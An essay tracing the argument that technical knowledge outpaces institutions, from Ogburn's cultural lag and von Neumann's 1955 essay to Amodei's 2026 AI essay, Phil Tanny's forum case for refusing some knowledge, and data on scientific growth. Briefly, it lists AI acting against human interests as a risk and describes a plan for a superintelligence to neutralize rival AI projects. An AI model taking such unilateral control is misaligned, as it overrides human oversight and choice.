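# Adapting Social Institutions to an Accelerating Growth of Knowledge

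## The claim that technology has outgrown our institutions

Since the early twentieth century, some sociologists, physicists and technologists have argued that people gain new technical powers faster than they adapt the laws, agencies, treaties and customs that govern how those powers are used. Early versions of the argument concerned ordinary harms such as factory accidents. After 1945 it turned to human survival, because nuclear weapons might leave nobody alive to repair the damage. Proponents have since extended it to engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). If the argument is right, people cannot go on treating every new technology as they treated the car, which they sold for decades, despite many crashes, before fitting it with seat belts.

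The authors of the argument differ in emphasis, but the reasoning they share runs in five steps:

1. **Knowledge feeds on itself.** Each discovery supplies tools and ideas for further discoveries, so new powers arrive at a growing rate. This is the "knowledge explosion".
2. **Some new powers can do irreparable harm.** With most technologies people learn from accidents. With a few, one accident or one attack could be too many.
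3. **Institutions change more slowly than technology.** Legislators, regulators and diplomats need years or decades to respond to a new power, and by then others have appeared.
4. **The risks therefore add up.** Each ungoverned power brings its own chance of disaster, and even a small chance grows if it persists. A steady 1 percent a year comes to about 63 percent over a century.
5. **So collective behavior must change.** Dealing with one technology at a time will not keep up, and people have to alter how they respond to new knowledge in general.

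Evidence can settle, at least roughly, whether discoveries are speeding up and whether lawmakers trail behind them. That the risks add up is a further claim. New knowledge also removes dangers, as vaccines did, so the total rises only if new dangers arrive faster than people remove old ones. The conclusion that institutions must change also leaves open how they should change. The essayist Phil Tanny wants people to give up the assumption that more knowledge is always better, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" points toward far stronger policing and global governance. Others who accepted most of the premises thought there was no general remedy.

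An *institution* is a lasting set of rules, bodies or customs through which people act together. Examples include the traffic code, the office that issues driving licenses, and the habit of pulling over for an ambulance.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's future prospects. A war that left no survivors, or none who could ever rebuild, would be an existential catastrophe, while one that killed a hundred million people would be horrific but not existential if the survivors could rebuild.

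A *collective action problem* arises when each person gains by doing something that leaves everyone worse off if they all do it. When one spectator at a football match stands up to see better, the people behind have to stand too. Soon the whole crowd is standing, which is more tiring and gives them no better view than before, but anyone who sits down alone can't see the match. A country or company that holds back from a dangerous technology while its rivals press ahead is in a similar position, which is why people who argue that technology has outgrown our institutions so often call for shared rules.

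### From factory accidents to the atomic bomb

In 1922, the American sociologist William F. Ogburn named the slowness of institutions "cultural lag". He distinguished material culture (tools, machines, buildings and goods) from adaptive culture (the customs, laws and forms of government with which people adjust to their material conditions). He argued that in modern times material culture usually changes first, and people suffer under rules that no longer fit their conditions until new ones replace them. The encyclopedia article *Cultural Lag* gives his best-known example, in which road builders took years to adapt roads to the speed of the new automobiles.

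Ogburn estimated the length of one lag, in compensation for workplace injuries. Under American common law, an injured worker had to sue the employer and show negligence. This was tolerable on farms and in small workshops, where accidents were few and employers and workers knew each other. Machine industry made accidents common, and Ogburn judged that the country needed automatic compensation by some point between 1850 and 1870. Most states did not have it until about 1915, roughly half a century later. Projecting later accident rates backward, he estimated that 300,000 men in industrial occupations died in accidents between 1870 and 1910. Germany and Austria had similar machines but passed compensation laws in the 1880s. The length of a lag therefore depends at least as much on politics as on technology, which counts against treating slowness as a fixed property of institutions.

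Ogburn also held that material culture grows ever faster, because each invention gives people more to build the next one from. If so, the lags would pile up, perhaps until people cleared them away all at once in a revolution. His account contains most of the modern argument, but not the possibility of a harm that a late law could never address. Half a century without compensation was cruel to the injured and their families, but the country survived and could still pass the laws in 1915.

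Ogburn's critics objected to how he measured lag. Computing a lag requires the date on which the law *should* have changed, which is a policy judgment that statistics can't supply. Ogburn admitted that such dates were hard to fix. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of the concept's history, attributes its long popularity to this mixture of judgment and measurement, which let social scientists take sides on public questions while appearing to measure something. The psychologist Floyd Allport, reviewing the theory in an essay also called *Social Change*, admired the treatment of lag but objected that Ogburn wrote of culture as an entity separate from human action. The objection has some force, because saying that "culture lagged" on workers' compensation hides the employers, judges and legislators who were slow to act, each for their own reasons.

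The concept was losing ground when atomic power briefly revived it. In May 1946 Albert Einstein, who chaired the new Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, sent a telegram asking for support. In the text reproduced by Det danske Fredsakademi, a Danish peace archive, he wrote, "The unleashed power of the atom has changed everything save our modes of thinking", and concluded that humanity was drifting toward catastrophe. In a letter sent over his name the following January, the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists (1947) wrote that atomic energy could not fit into "narrow nationalisms" because it could not be kept secret or defended against. Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein’s Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction* recounts that he wanted an institutional remedy, a supranational organization strong enough to make war impossible for any country.

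In the last days of his life, Einstein signed one more appeal, the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. The philosopher Bertrand Russell drafted it and released it in London in July 1955, after Einstein's death, with the names of eleven prominent intellectuals, most of them physicists. By then the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, and the manifesto asked, "Shall we put an end to the human race; or shall mankind renounce war?" The signatories urged people to "learn to think in a new way" and to stop asking which steps would bring their own side victory. They valued an agreement to give up nuclear weapons as a first step, but thought the institution of war itself had to be abolished, because they expected both sides to start making hydrogen bombs again as soon as a war broke out.

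### Von Neumann's "Can We Survive Technology?"

A month before the manifesto, John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician much closer to the weapons, had published a more general analysis. He had helped to found game theory and designed early computers, one of which did calculations for the hydrogen bomb, and in 1955 he sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission. *Fortune* magazine had asked a group of eminent Americans to picture the country in 1980 under the title "The Fabulous Future". Most did so, according to *Americans to Celebrate* (Ellenberg, 2025). Von Neumann's *Can we survive technology?* (1955) instead described a "rapidly maturing crisis", which he attributed to an environment "both undersized and underorganized" for its technology.

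Von Neumann's explanation depends on what he called a safety factor, which was room to expand. Technology could always spread over more territory, and small political units could always combine into larger ones. He credited this room with letting industry grow steadily more powerful from the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth without wrecking the societies around it.

Von Neumann argued that more powerful technology needs more territory. Industrialization brought cheaper energy, easier control of processes and faster communication, all of which speed up large operations. He observed that people mostly used this speed to do larger things in the same time, rather than the same things in less time, because human reaction times, habits and psychology set the pace of most activities and do not change. For example, a ministry that needs a week to deal with the affairs of a province would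 still take a week if it had railways and the telegraph, but it could deal with an empire. Each gain in speed thus enlarged the area that a decision affected, and the tensions this caused could be accommodated as long as there was a larger area to grow into. Von Neumann thought that by 1955 people had reached the limit set by the size of the planet, or come very near it.

He found the earliest signs in war. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to survive as military units, and only Russia could take a major defeat without collapsing. After 1945 better aircraft and communications might have made Russia too small as well. Nuclear weapons completed a development that had begun without them. Soon, he wrote, existing nations would be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900. A minor invention might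 decide a conflict before the other side had time to devise a countermeasure. This could happen without anyone blundering, because the danger came from the mismatch between the reach of the technology and the size of the political units that used it.

Much of the essay surveys the technologies von Neumann saw coming. He expected nuclear energy to become perhaps as free as air within a few decades, and automation to spread through industry and planning. He also thought deliberate climate control was realistic. He noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, and that spreading a thin layer of dark material over ice fields could melt them, for an investment comparable to building a railway system. All these technologies were useful, but all could also serve as weapons. Their effects could travel from any point on Earth to any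 other, so a country that altered the Arctic would change its neighbors' weather, even without their consent.

These forecasts have a mixed record. Energy is not free, nobody deliberately controls the climate, and 1980 passed without a nuclear war. The point about reach has held up much better, and carbon dioxide, which he mentioned in passing, is now the standard example.

The obvious response is to ban the dangerous technologies, and von Neumann dismissed this as a "pseudosolution". His case has several parts, which are not equally strong:

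- Technologies and the sciences beneath them are so entangled that suppressing one for good would, in the long run, mean stopping technical progress altogether.
- Useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. Governments had tried something similar when they classified military science, and their secrets lasted perhaps five years.
- Anyone who broke a ban would gain an advantage over those who kept it, so it would need worldwide enforcement. But an authority able to enforce it would have to be so effective that its existence would mean the world had already solved its international problems.
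- Prohibition goes against the whole outlook of industrial civilization. People might accept it after the disasters they feared had happened, and even two world wars had not disillusioned them that far.

The enforcement point is probably the hardest of the four to answer, because it describes a collective action problem whose solution requires the cooperation that is missing. The comparison with military secrets is weaker than it looks. Von Neumann conceded that in military matters a gain of even a few years could be important, but said that a ban on a dangerous technology would have to last. That is true if the aim is to get rid of the technology, but if the aim is to gain time to prepare for it, as in the 2026 calls to slow AI, a delay of five years might help a good deal. Apart from the problem of who would enforce a ban, his argument applies mainly to permanent prohibition, not temporary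 restraint.

He would have preferred nations to give up war, but he did not count on it. The practical reasons for giving it up were stronger than ever, but he expected the emotional ones to fade with the memory of 1939–45, as the revulsion that followed the First World War had faded within twenty years. He thought nations would instead have to rely on "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He wrote that there was no cure for progress, and that anyone who looked for automatically safe channels for it would be frustrated.

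Von Neumann said in 1955 that people would have to develop new political forms, but he did not describe them. He reasoned that even small technical changes transform political and social relations, that experience shows nobody can predict how, and that most first guesses turn out to be wrong. In the closing lines, which the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note* reprints, he declined to give a recipe and named only the human qualities required: "patience, flexibility, intelligence". His most hopeful point was that the species had faced similar tests before and seemed to have an inborn ability to come through.

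The last consolation, that humanity has passed similar tests before, is the weakest part of the essay. Any species that can look back on its past tests has passed them all, so the record would look the same whether the odds had been good or terrible. If the essay's own analysis is right, the earlier tests were also not very similar, because people then had room to expand and that room had since run out.

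### Future shock and technological adolescence

The American writer Alvin Toffler focused on the pace of human reactions, which von Neumann had treated as a constant. In *Future Shock* (1970) he argued that "too much change in too short a time" makes people break down, as travelers do in a foreign culture. To convey the acceleration, he divided the last 50,000 years into some 800 lifetimes of about 62 years each. People spent around 650 of these in caves, large numbers of them saw a printed word only in the last six, and nobody used an electric motor until the last two. Toffler wanted public bodies to screen technologies before release, and proposed a "technology ombudsman" to investigate complaints about irresponsible uses. His evidence for the breakdown came largely from studies in which people fell ill more often after many changes in their personal lives, such as a divorce or a new job.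 These studies do not show that technical change makes a whole society ill, and they have little bearing on whether a legislature can keep up.

The astronomer Carl Sagan described a species that has acquired the means to destroy itself, but not yet the wisdom to live with them, as being in its "technological adolescence", and the image has stuck. The stage ends when the species either matures or dies out. In *Cosmos* (1980), Sagan reasoned that a radio signal from another civilization would be valuable even before anyone decoded it, because it would prove that someone had survived this stage. The image is more hopeful than anything in von Neumann, but it also assumes more. We know that adolescents usually grow up because there have been billions of them, whereas we know of only one technological species and can't yet tell whether it will survive.

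In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took the phrase as his starting point in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). He recalls a scene in the film of Sagan's novel *Contact* in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilization how it survived this period without destroying itself. He thinks humanity is about to receive almost unimaginable power, and that it is "deeply unclear" whether its social, political and technological systems are mature enough to wield it.

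The power he means is specific. By "powerful AI" he understands a system that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought in January 2026 that it might be as little as one or two years away. Part of his reason is a current and unusually literal case of knowledge feeding on itself. AI already wrote much of the code at Anthropic, which sped up work on the next generation of AI. He sorts the dangers into five kinds:

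- AI systems that act against human interests of their own accord
- terrorists or other small groups who use AI to cause mass destruction
- governments or companies that use it to seize power
- mass unemployment and extreme concentration of wealth
- the indirect effects of a century's progress arriving within a decade

The indirect effects are closest to the older argument. They would arise even if every AI system behaved well and nobody misused one, because so much else would change so quickly.

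Amodei's view on whether AI development can be stopped is very close to von Neumann's. The recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company holds back, others will build it almost as soon, and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian states would carry on. He sees no way to enforce an agreement with those states, and he doesn't expect much restraint at home, given the trillions of dollars a year at stake. "This is the trap", he writes, in what Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called his bleakest passage. He means that the prize is so great that civilization finds it very hard to impose any restraint at all. However, he thinks that if democracies deny advanced chips to autocracies, they might gain a lead of a few years and use some of that time to build AI more carefully. Von Neumann had set aside this kind of temporary advantage as too short to matter.

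Amodei is also an interested party, since his company builds the technology he warns about and competes in the race he calls a trap. In a broadly friendly reply, *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) advises policymakers to take Amodei's views seriously while remembering how much he has at stake. Frazier worries more about haste. American states were already passing AI rules with little evidence that they would work, such as orders that chatbot companies remind users, in some proposals every hour, that they are talking to a machine. Amodei reports something similar at Anthropic, whose voluntary safety rules sometimes drew lines that looked important in advance and silly later. Both cases complicate the claim that institutions lag behind technology, because the rules came early and were wrong. Frazier suggests writing laws that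 expire unless legislators renew them, and requiring that data be collected in the meantime on whether they work.

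## The argument for giving up "more is better" about knowledge

Von Neumann doubted that dangerous technology had any general remedy, and Amodei writes mainly about one technology. Phil Tanny, a Florida essayist who is not an academic, wants people to make a more basic change and give up the assumption that they should learn as much as possible as fast as possible. He has argued for this mostly on internet forums. His essays cover the whole argument in a few pages, and the readers who replied to him found most of its weak points.

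The fullest version of this argument is *Our Relationship With Knowledge*, which was on the Progress Forum, a discussion site about human progress, by January 2023. An account there called TannyTalk used the essay to argue against speeding up progress and linked to the website tannytalk.com. Tanny makes the same case in the same phrases under his full name on another forum, LessWrong, so it is fairly certain that he wrote the essay.

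In July 2018, someone called Jake posted an earlier, nearly identical version, *The Knowledge Explosion* (Jake, 2018), on The Philosophy Forum. Jake is very probably Tanny, but the evidence is circumstantial. Whole paragraphs match word for word, and Jake mentions having just spent months raising the subject of nuclear weapons on a group blog of academic philosophers. That spring, a commenter whom another reader addressed as "Phil" had asked, under the Blog of the APA's *What Are You Reading on Friedrich Nietzsche* (2018), whether Nietzsche could help with nuclear weapons and "the accelerating knowledge explosion". Nobody in the Philosophy Forum thread connects Jake with Tanny.

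### A rule that suited scarcity

Tanny begins with food. For most of history people lived close to starvation, so eating whatever they could get was a sensible rule. Where food is now plentiful, more people die of diseases related to obesity than of hunger, and the old rule does harm. People have to weigh harms and benefits, and sometimes refuse food they would like.

He thinks the same has happened with knowledge. When it was scarce, people were right to seek as much as they could. Now it is growing in every direction at an increasing rate, but they still follow what he calls a nineteenth-century philosophy. His remedy, as with food, is to become choosier, which will sometimes mean "saying no to some new knowledge". He doesn't want people to abandon knowledge, which he says is to humans what wings are to a bird.

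The comparison shows that a rule can work for thousands of years and then fail because conditions have changed, so a long record of success is weak evidence that "more is better" is still right. But it can't show that conditions have changed for knowledge, and in some ways it misleads. Overeating harms people through the total amount they eat, whereas the harm from knowledge comes from particular discoveries. Preventing that harm therefore requires recognizing the dangerous discoveries, and simply learning less would help little.

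In 2018, a forum member called ChatteringMonkey objected that people control their own diet, but individuals don't produce the knowledge that threatens civilization. Governments fund that research for power and economic gain, whatever their citizens think about knowledge. Jake replied that in a democracy voters and taxpayers are the state. That is partly true, but it leaves out rival countries. A person who diets gets healthier even if the neighbors don't diet, while a country that gives up a line of weapons research may end up weaker than its rivals.

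### Powers that need managing every day

To explain why abundance could be dangerous, Tanny argues that until now people have made progress, made mistakes, cleaned up and made more progress. Even the Second World War fitted this pattern, because conventional explosives were too weak to destroy civilization. Nuclear weapons do not, because people must manage them successfully every day for as long as they exist, and one failure could destroy civilization.

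Jake illustrates the point with a false alarm of June 1980, quoting an account in *The New Yorker*. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told by phone at night that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way, and then that the number was 2,200. He was about to call the president and recommend a counterattack when he learned in a third call that it was a mistake. Investigators traced the false alarm to a faulty 46-cent computer chip. Deterrence is meant to stop a rational enemy from attacking on purpose, and it gives much less protection against accidents like this.

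Tanny also argues that parents limit children's power because children's judgment is limited, yet people assume that everyone can handle any power science delivers once they turn 18. ChatteringMonkey replies that parents forbid machine guns but allow water pistols, so the principle is useless until someone specifies which powers to restrict. Another problem is that humanity has no equivalent of a parent, with better judgment and the strength to enforce limits.

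Jake also leaves unclear how much damage "one bad day" would do. In 2018 he wrote that a single mistake with such a power "is sufficient" to crash civilization and prevent its renewal, but in the later essay he wrote "may be sufficient". When a reader pointed out that nuclear war need not kill everyone, Jake agreed and said he meant the collapse of modern civilization. But if the survivors could rebuild, such a collapse would be neither an existential catastrophe nor the end of progress. His conclusion depends on the stronger claim, because he uses permanent loss to argue that no amount of benefit can make up for the danger.

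### The assembly line

The argument so far would hold even if knowledge were not accelerating, because even a small daily chance of failure adds up when a fixed arsenal must be managed perfectly forever. Tanny brings in acceleration when he considers what would happen if people solved the nuclear problem. In *Our Relationship With Knowledge* he argues that this would only buy time, because the "assembly line" that produced nuclear weapons would go on to produce other powers as large, at an ever faster rate.

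A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site popular with people who work on existential risk, develops the image with a worker at the end of a packing line in an Amazon warehouse. Business is booming, and the packages come faster every week. The worker keeps up for a while by working hard and cleverly, but the line keeps accelerating and human ability has limits, so eventually the only option is to slow the line.

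Some invented numbers show what must be true for this argument to hold. Suppose one new technology able to wreck civilization arrives per decade, and this rate doubles every 20 years. Institutions can initially control two per decade, and every 20 years they become able to control one more per decade. The third column of the table below shows this case, and the fourth shows what happens if their capacity doubles every 20 years instead.

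| Year | New dangers per decade | Capacity if it gains one every 20 years | Capacity if it doubles every 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 40 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 60 | 8 | 5 | 16 |
| 80 | 16 | 6 | 32 |

In the first case, institutions have spare capacity for decades, which might make the people running them complacent. After 40 years, dangers arrive faster than institutions can handle them. Two or three are uncontrolled by year 60, and about fifteen by year 80. In the second case, the dangers accelerate as before, but institutions can always handle twice as many as arrive, so they never fall behind.

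Acceleration alone therefore isn't enough to establish Tanny's conclusion. The dangers must also grow faster than capacity, though the difference doesn't have to be large. If capacity doubled every 30 years, the dangers would overtake it after 60 years, and if it doubled every 25 years, after 100. In general, if capacity starts out *k* times as large as the arrival rate of dangers, and the dangers double every *D* years and capacity every *C* years, the dangers overtake capacity after log₂ *k* ÷ (1/*D* − 1/*C*) years. If *C* is equal to *D* or smaller, and institutions start ahead, the dangers never overtake capacity.

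Tanny's evidence for the gap is what he calls the "glacial pace of human maturity development". He doesn't measure it, and it may be the wrong thing to measure. Air traffic controllers are probably no more mature than they were in 1950, but they can handle far more aircraft because they have radar, computers and better procedures. In a reply to Tanny, the writer Jason Crawford pointed out that knowledge is only one of several self-reinforcing causes of growth. He argued that growth would be much slower if people kept all their knowledge but lost their wealth, infrastructure and institutions. Crawford was talking about growth in general, but if institutions also build on themselves, their capacity may accelerate too. Finding out whether it keeps pace with knowledge would take evidence about real laws and agencies.

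The warehouse comparison understates the problem in one respect. A package leaves the building once the worker has packed it, but nuclear weapons have stayed, and people have had to keep managing them. If every new danger needs permanent attention, the total number is what matters, and it grows even when new dangers arrive at a constant rate. One new danger per decade would leave ten to watch after a century. Jake comes close to this point when he says that managing one vast power is one thing and managing 23 is another. I think this is the better version of his argument because it doesn't depend on acceleration, though it assumes that people rarely get rid of a danger for good.

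Tanny concludes that work on particular risks, including AI safety, is like mopping up puddles when there is a hole in the roof. Duncan Sabien, who has worked on teaching rational thinking, told him that most people who worry about existential risk would agree that the growth of knowledge producing these risks is the root problem, or at least as important as the risks themselves. Tanny asked where their articles about it were. The question is reasonable, but working on particular risks makes sense if nobody knows how to fix the root problem.

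### Choosing what to refuse

Anyone who wants to refuse some knowledge has to decide which. A philosopher posting as Doug objected that Jake's argument applied to technology but not to knowledge in general, since learning the next digit of pi endangers nobody. Jake answered that everything is connected. He said that mathematics helps make nuclear weapons possible and that atomic research began as simple curiosity about nature.

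This answer weakens Tanny's own case, because if harmless curiosity can lead to the bomb, nobody could have known in advance which knowledge to refuse. Von Neumann used the same entanglement of harmless and dangerous knowledge to argue against bans. Tanny would do better to say that people can wait to refuse until the danger is clear. The first atomic researchers could not have foreseen Hiroshima, but the scientists of the Manhattan Project knew they were making a bomb. Refusing at that stage takes much less foresight, although by then people are mostly refusing to build something rather than to know it.

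ChatteringMonkey was readier to accept restrictions at this stage, and pointed out that the first atomic bombs cost billions of dollars, which hardly anyone could pay alone. Earlier in the thread, Jake had raised a harder case: genetic engineering was getting cheaper, and he asked what would stop a neighbor from creating new life forms in the garage. Both are right about their own examples. Governments can watch the enormous factories that some weapons require and leave the physics in the textbooks. But if the equipment is cheap, the instructions are most of what someone needs to make the weapon, and refusing knowledge becomes a much more serious proposal.

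Scientists also follow "more is better" less strictly than Tanny suggests. Nick Bostrom introduced the term *information hazard* in 2011 for a risk that arises from the spread of true information. *Information Hazards* mentions accepted exceptions to the general rule in favor of knowledge, such as withholding information from people during experiments to avoid placebo effects and other biases. ChatteringMonkey noted that most funding agencies already have ethics boards. Jake replied by asking whether the scientific community as a whole had ever agreed not to learn something. The only example he got was a national policy against funding research with direct military uses, which falls well short of such an agreement.

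Doug's other main objection was that knowledge also removes dangers. For example, people need to learn what is causing climate change, how to slow it, and perhaps how to remove carbon from the air. Jake replied that even if the benefits of science outweigh the harms by a thousand to one, they count for nothing if the harm is a collapse that wipes them all out. But if some piece of knowledge would prevent a collapse, refusing it could also lose everything, and Jake's argument gives no way to tell knowledge that would prevent a collapse from knowledge that would cause one. Stephen McAleese made a similar point to Tanny about AI. He argued that delaying a superintelligent system that could reduce most other risks might leave people exposed for longer to engineered organisms or molecular nanotechnology.

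A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that people have often done great damage by suppressing knowledge they mistakenly believed was harmful. Tanny could answer that people can usually undo such a mistake by lifting the ban, whereas nobody can make a weapon's design secret again once it has spread. That is a good reason to lean toward caution in a few extreme cases, but a weaker one when the ban itself causes deaths or when the knowledge was needed to avert a disaster.

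Suppression can also defeat its own purpose. *We summarized the top info hazard articles*, a digest written for the same forum, explains that visible censorship draws attention to what it hides because it is interesting in itself, offends people, and signals that the information is worth having. For example, a public list of forbidden experiments would be useful to a terrorist. The EA Forum's *Information hazard* leaves the general question of suppression open, since the answer depends partly on what suppression would achieve and partly on moral views, such as whether knowledge is good in itself.

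### The most optimistic actor decides

In 2018 ChatteringMonkey called the thesis too abstract to be useful because it gives policymakers no guidance on what to do. Jake admitted he had no solution, but pointed to the Amish, who accept some modern technology and decline the rest without calamity. But the Amish live in a country that has refused very little technology and that defends them, so their example doesn't show that a whole country could do the same.

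On LessWrong, Tanny did propose a definite rule, which he called "Acting Like Adults". Under it, people should not create a new technology that poses an existential risk until they have credibly worked out how to make the last one safe. In practice, he wrote, this would mean ending all funding for AI and synthetic biology, among other things. Nobody has made nuclear weapons safe in the eighty years since their invention, so the rule would probably halt those fields indefinitely.

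McAleese replied that the rule runs into the *unilateralist's curse*. When several actors can each take a step that affects everyone, and each judges separately whether it is a good idea, the most optimistic of them decides for all. Suppose ten laboratories could each build a technology that is in fact too dangerous to build. Each studies the matter carefully and in good faith, and has a 90 percent chance of reaching the right conclusion. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, which leaves a 65 percent chance that at least one goes ahead. With twenty laboratories, that chance rises to 88 percent.

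If the ten laboratories needed a majority vote to proceed, the chance of a wrong decision would fall to about 1 in 7,000. These figures assume that the laboratories make their mistakes independently. Real laboratories read the same papers and talk to each other, which tends to weaken the curse, but they also compete, and the hope of profit can bias them all toward optimism. The voting example also shows a problem for Tanny's proposal, because avoiding the curse requires a binding joint decision and the proposal has no body that could make one.

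Tanny agreed that this was a huge obstacle, and it closely resembles a challenge he liked to put to others. When someone described the work on cooperation between the big AI laboratories, he asked whether they were having any luck with Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean ones. If a safety plan fails because it can't bind engineers in rival states, a plan to refuse knowledge fails for the same reason, and possibly sooner. A safety technique may be worth using even if rivals ignore it, but a country that is alone in refusing a dangerous discovery gives up the benefits and, as ChatteringMonkey pointed out, still faces the danger once somebody else makes it.

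Refusal could still gain time. Bitter Crank, another member of The Philosophy Forum, observed that the knowledge of how to make atomic weapons spread from country to country and that nobody had to reinvent it from nothing. This is somewhat overstated, because several of those countries did much of the work themselves. But to the extent that latecomers copy, restraint by whoever is ahead delays everyone, and the curse is weaker than in the simple model.

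Another possibility is force. Mitchell Porter, who had asked Tanny what he recommended, described a plan he attributed to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. An early superintelligent system would neutralize every other dangerous AI project, and people would use the time to decide what to do next. This plan would bind engineers in rival states. But someone would first have to build the most dangerous technology on the list, and people would then have to trust whoever controlled it.

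Tanny expected little from persuasion. As Jake, he thought it inevitable that someone would eventually set off a nuclear weapon in a big city, and that the shock might make change possible, as the pain of the Second World War had finally united Europe in peace. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument, that with the largest powers people get no chance to learn from disaster. The catastrophe would have to be terrible enough to change how the whole world treats knowledge, yet small enough that people could still act on the lesson.

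## Whether knowledge and its dangers are speeding up

In Tanny's assembly line analogy, trouble comes when dangers arrive faster than people learn to control them. Nobody keeps a count of dangers, so people who make this argument usually cite something easier to count, such as scientific papers or the test scores of AI models. But the argument involves four quantities: how much scientists publish, how much they discover, how soon anyone uses the discoveries, and how fast dangerous abilities spread. These can change independently. Scientists could publish twice as many papers without making anyone more dangerous, and ten more countries can acquire a weapon even if scientists discover nothing new.

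"Speeding up" is also ambiguous. A quantity that grows by 4 percent a year increases by a larger amount each year, but its doubling time stays the same. In a stronger sense, growth speeds up only when the doubling time gets shorter. Research on science before AI mostly shows the first kind, and the current dispute is about whether AI has started the second.

### More papers, from more researchers

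Derek de Solla Price, who pioneered the measurement of science in the 1950s and 1960s, held that science grows exponentially: "the bigger a thing is, the faster it grows". This expresses mathematically the premise that knowledge feeds on itself. But Price thought growth would eventually slow as science approached a ceiling, because people and money are limited.

In *Growth rates of modern science* (2020), Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz tested this by fitting growth curves to the cumulative number of publications in four large databases, the oldest going back to 1665. A single exponential curve gave growth of 4.1 percent a year, or a doubling every 17.3 years. This curve fitted the data for all publications together better than one that levels off, so Price's ceiling was not yet visible in 2018, when the data end. The early part of the curve is uncertain because the researchers had to estimate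 missing values for databases that start later.

A curve made of five segments, each with its own growth rate, fitted better still. Bornmann and colleagues connect the segments with events such as industrialization and the Second World War. In Britain, the one country with long enough economic records, the economy grew almost as fast as the number of publications, though the economic figures include inflation. Both findings suggest that the literature grew largely because richer countries paid for more scientists, and that this growth depended on peace as well as on earlier knowledge.

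The number of papers is also a poor measure of what is in them. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues tried to measure discovery more directly. They treated a technology's growth rate as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each one. If chips improve at a constant percentage rate while the number of people improving them rises, productivity per researcher must be falling.

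This happened with Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. To keep it going, the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that each researcher's productivity fell by about 6.8 percent a year, a rate that halves it roughly every ten years. The economists found the same pattern across a range of industries, products and firms, and the blog Nintil mentions a follow-up with similar results outside the United States.

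The think tank Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on the study objects to the word "harder" in the study's title. After 25 doublings, chips were more than 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds vastly more transistors than the first one did, and it would be odd to expect the same number of people to manage it. This is a fair complaint about the title, but it doesn't change the finding. Chip designers built on earlier chips, but that help was not enough to sustain a constant percentage rate of improvement, so companies had to keep hiring. Before AI, then, knowledge could build on itself only with a growing supply of people, which has limits.

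### Whether papers became less original

A separate line of research asks whether new work changes the direction of a field. In *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used a measure called the CD index. If a paper is disruptive, later researchers who cite it stop citing the work it was built on. If it consolidates a field, they cite both. Let *i* be the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, *j* the number that cite both, and *k* the number that cite only the references. The index is then

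(*i* − *j*) ÷ (*i* + *j* + *k*)

and runs from −1 for a purely consolidating paper to 1 for a purely disruptive one. For example, if six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both and two cite only its references, the score is 0.4. Measured five years after publication, average scores fell over the decades in every broad field, for both papers and patents, and fell fastest in the early years.

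The formula gives misleading scores when a database lists no references for a paper, because *j* and *k* are then zero and the paper scores a perfect 1 as soon as anyone cites it. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst and colleagues argued that this explains the trend, since older records are more often incomplete and so make older papers look more disruptive than they were. They looked up 100 papers recorded as having no references and found that 93 did have some. Once they allowed for the error, the decline disappeared for papers and shrank for patents.

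Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) answered with the critics' own data in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*. They removed every paper without references, and average disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. In the critics' statistical model, run on the original data, the score for papers fell by 0.082, nearly the difference between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize. They also found that, of the items they could check in the critics' sample, a fifth were not research, including 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books, which cite nothing.

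Park and his colleagues are defending their own result, but they make the stronger case on whether a decline exists. They also mention studies that found disruptiveness rising in young fields such as AI and fetal surgery, which would be strange if bad records explained the whole decline.

The decline in average disruptiveness matters less to the argument about danger than it may seem. The average can fall while the number of disruptive papers holds steady or rises, because there are so many more papers. A discovery can also be dangerous without being disruptive. For example, a team that makes a known weapon cheaper or easier to build will probably cite all the earlier work on it.

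### AI as a researcher

These studies describe research by people, but by 2026 AI systems were doing some research themselves, most visibly in mathematics. In September an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. The problem, which concerns the equations for the flow of liquids and gases, had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI has also published results on long-standing questions in geometry, cryptography and the theory of computation. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because it requires no laboratory and others can check a proof without repeating an experiment.

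AI research matters most for the knowledge explosion because better AI can speed up further AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of the company's own work published in November, estimates how often its AI agents finished research tasks without help. The success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks that would take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

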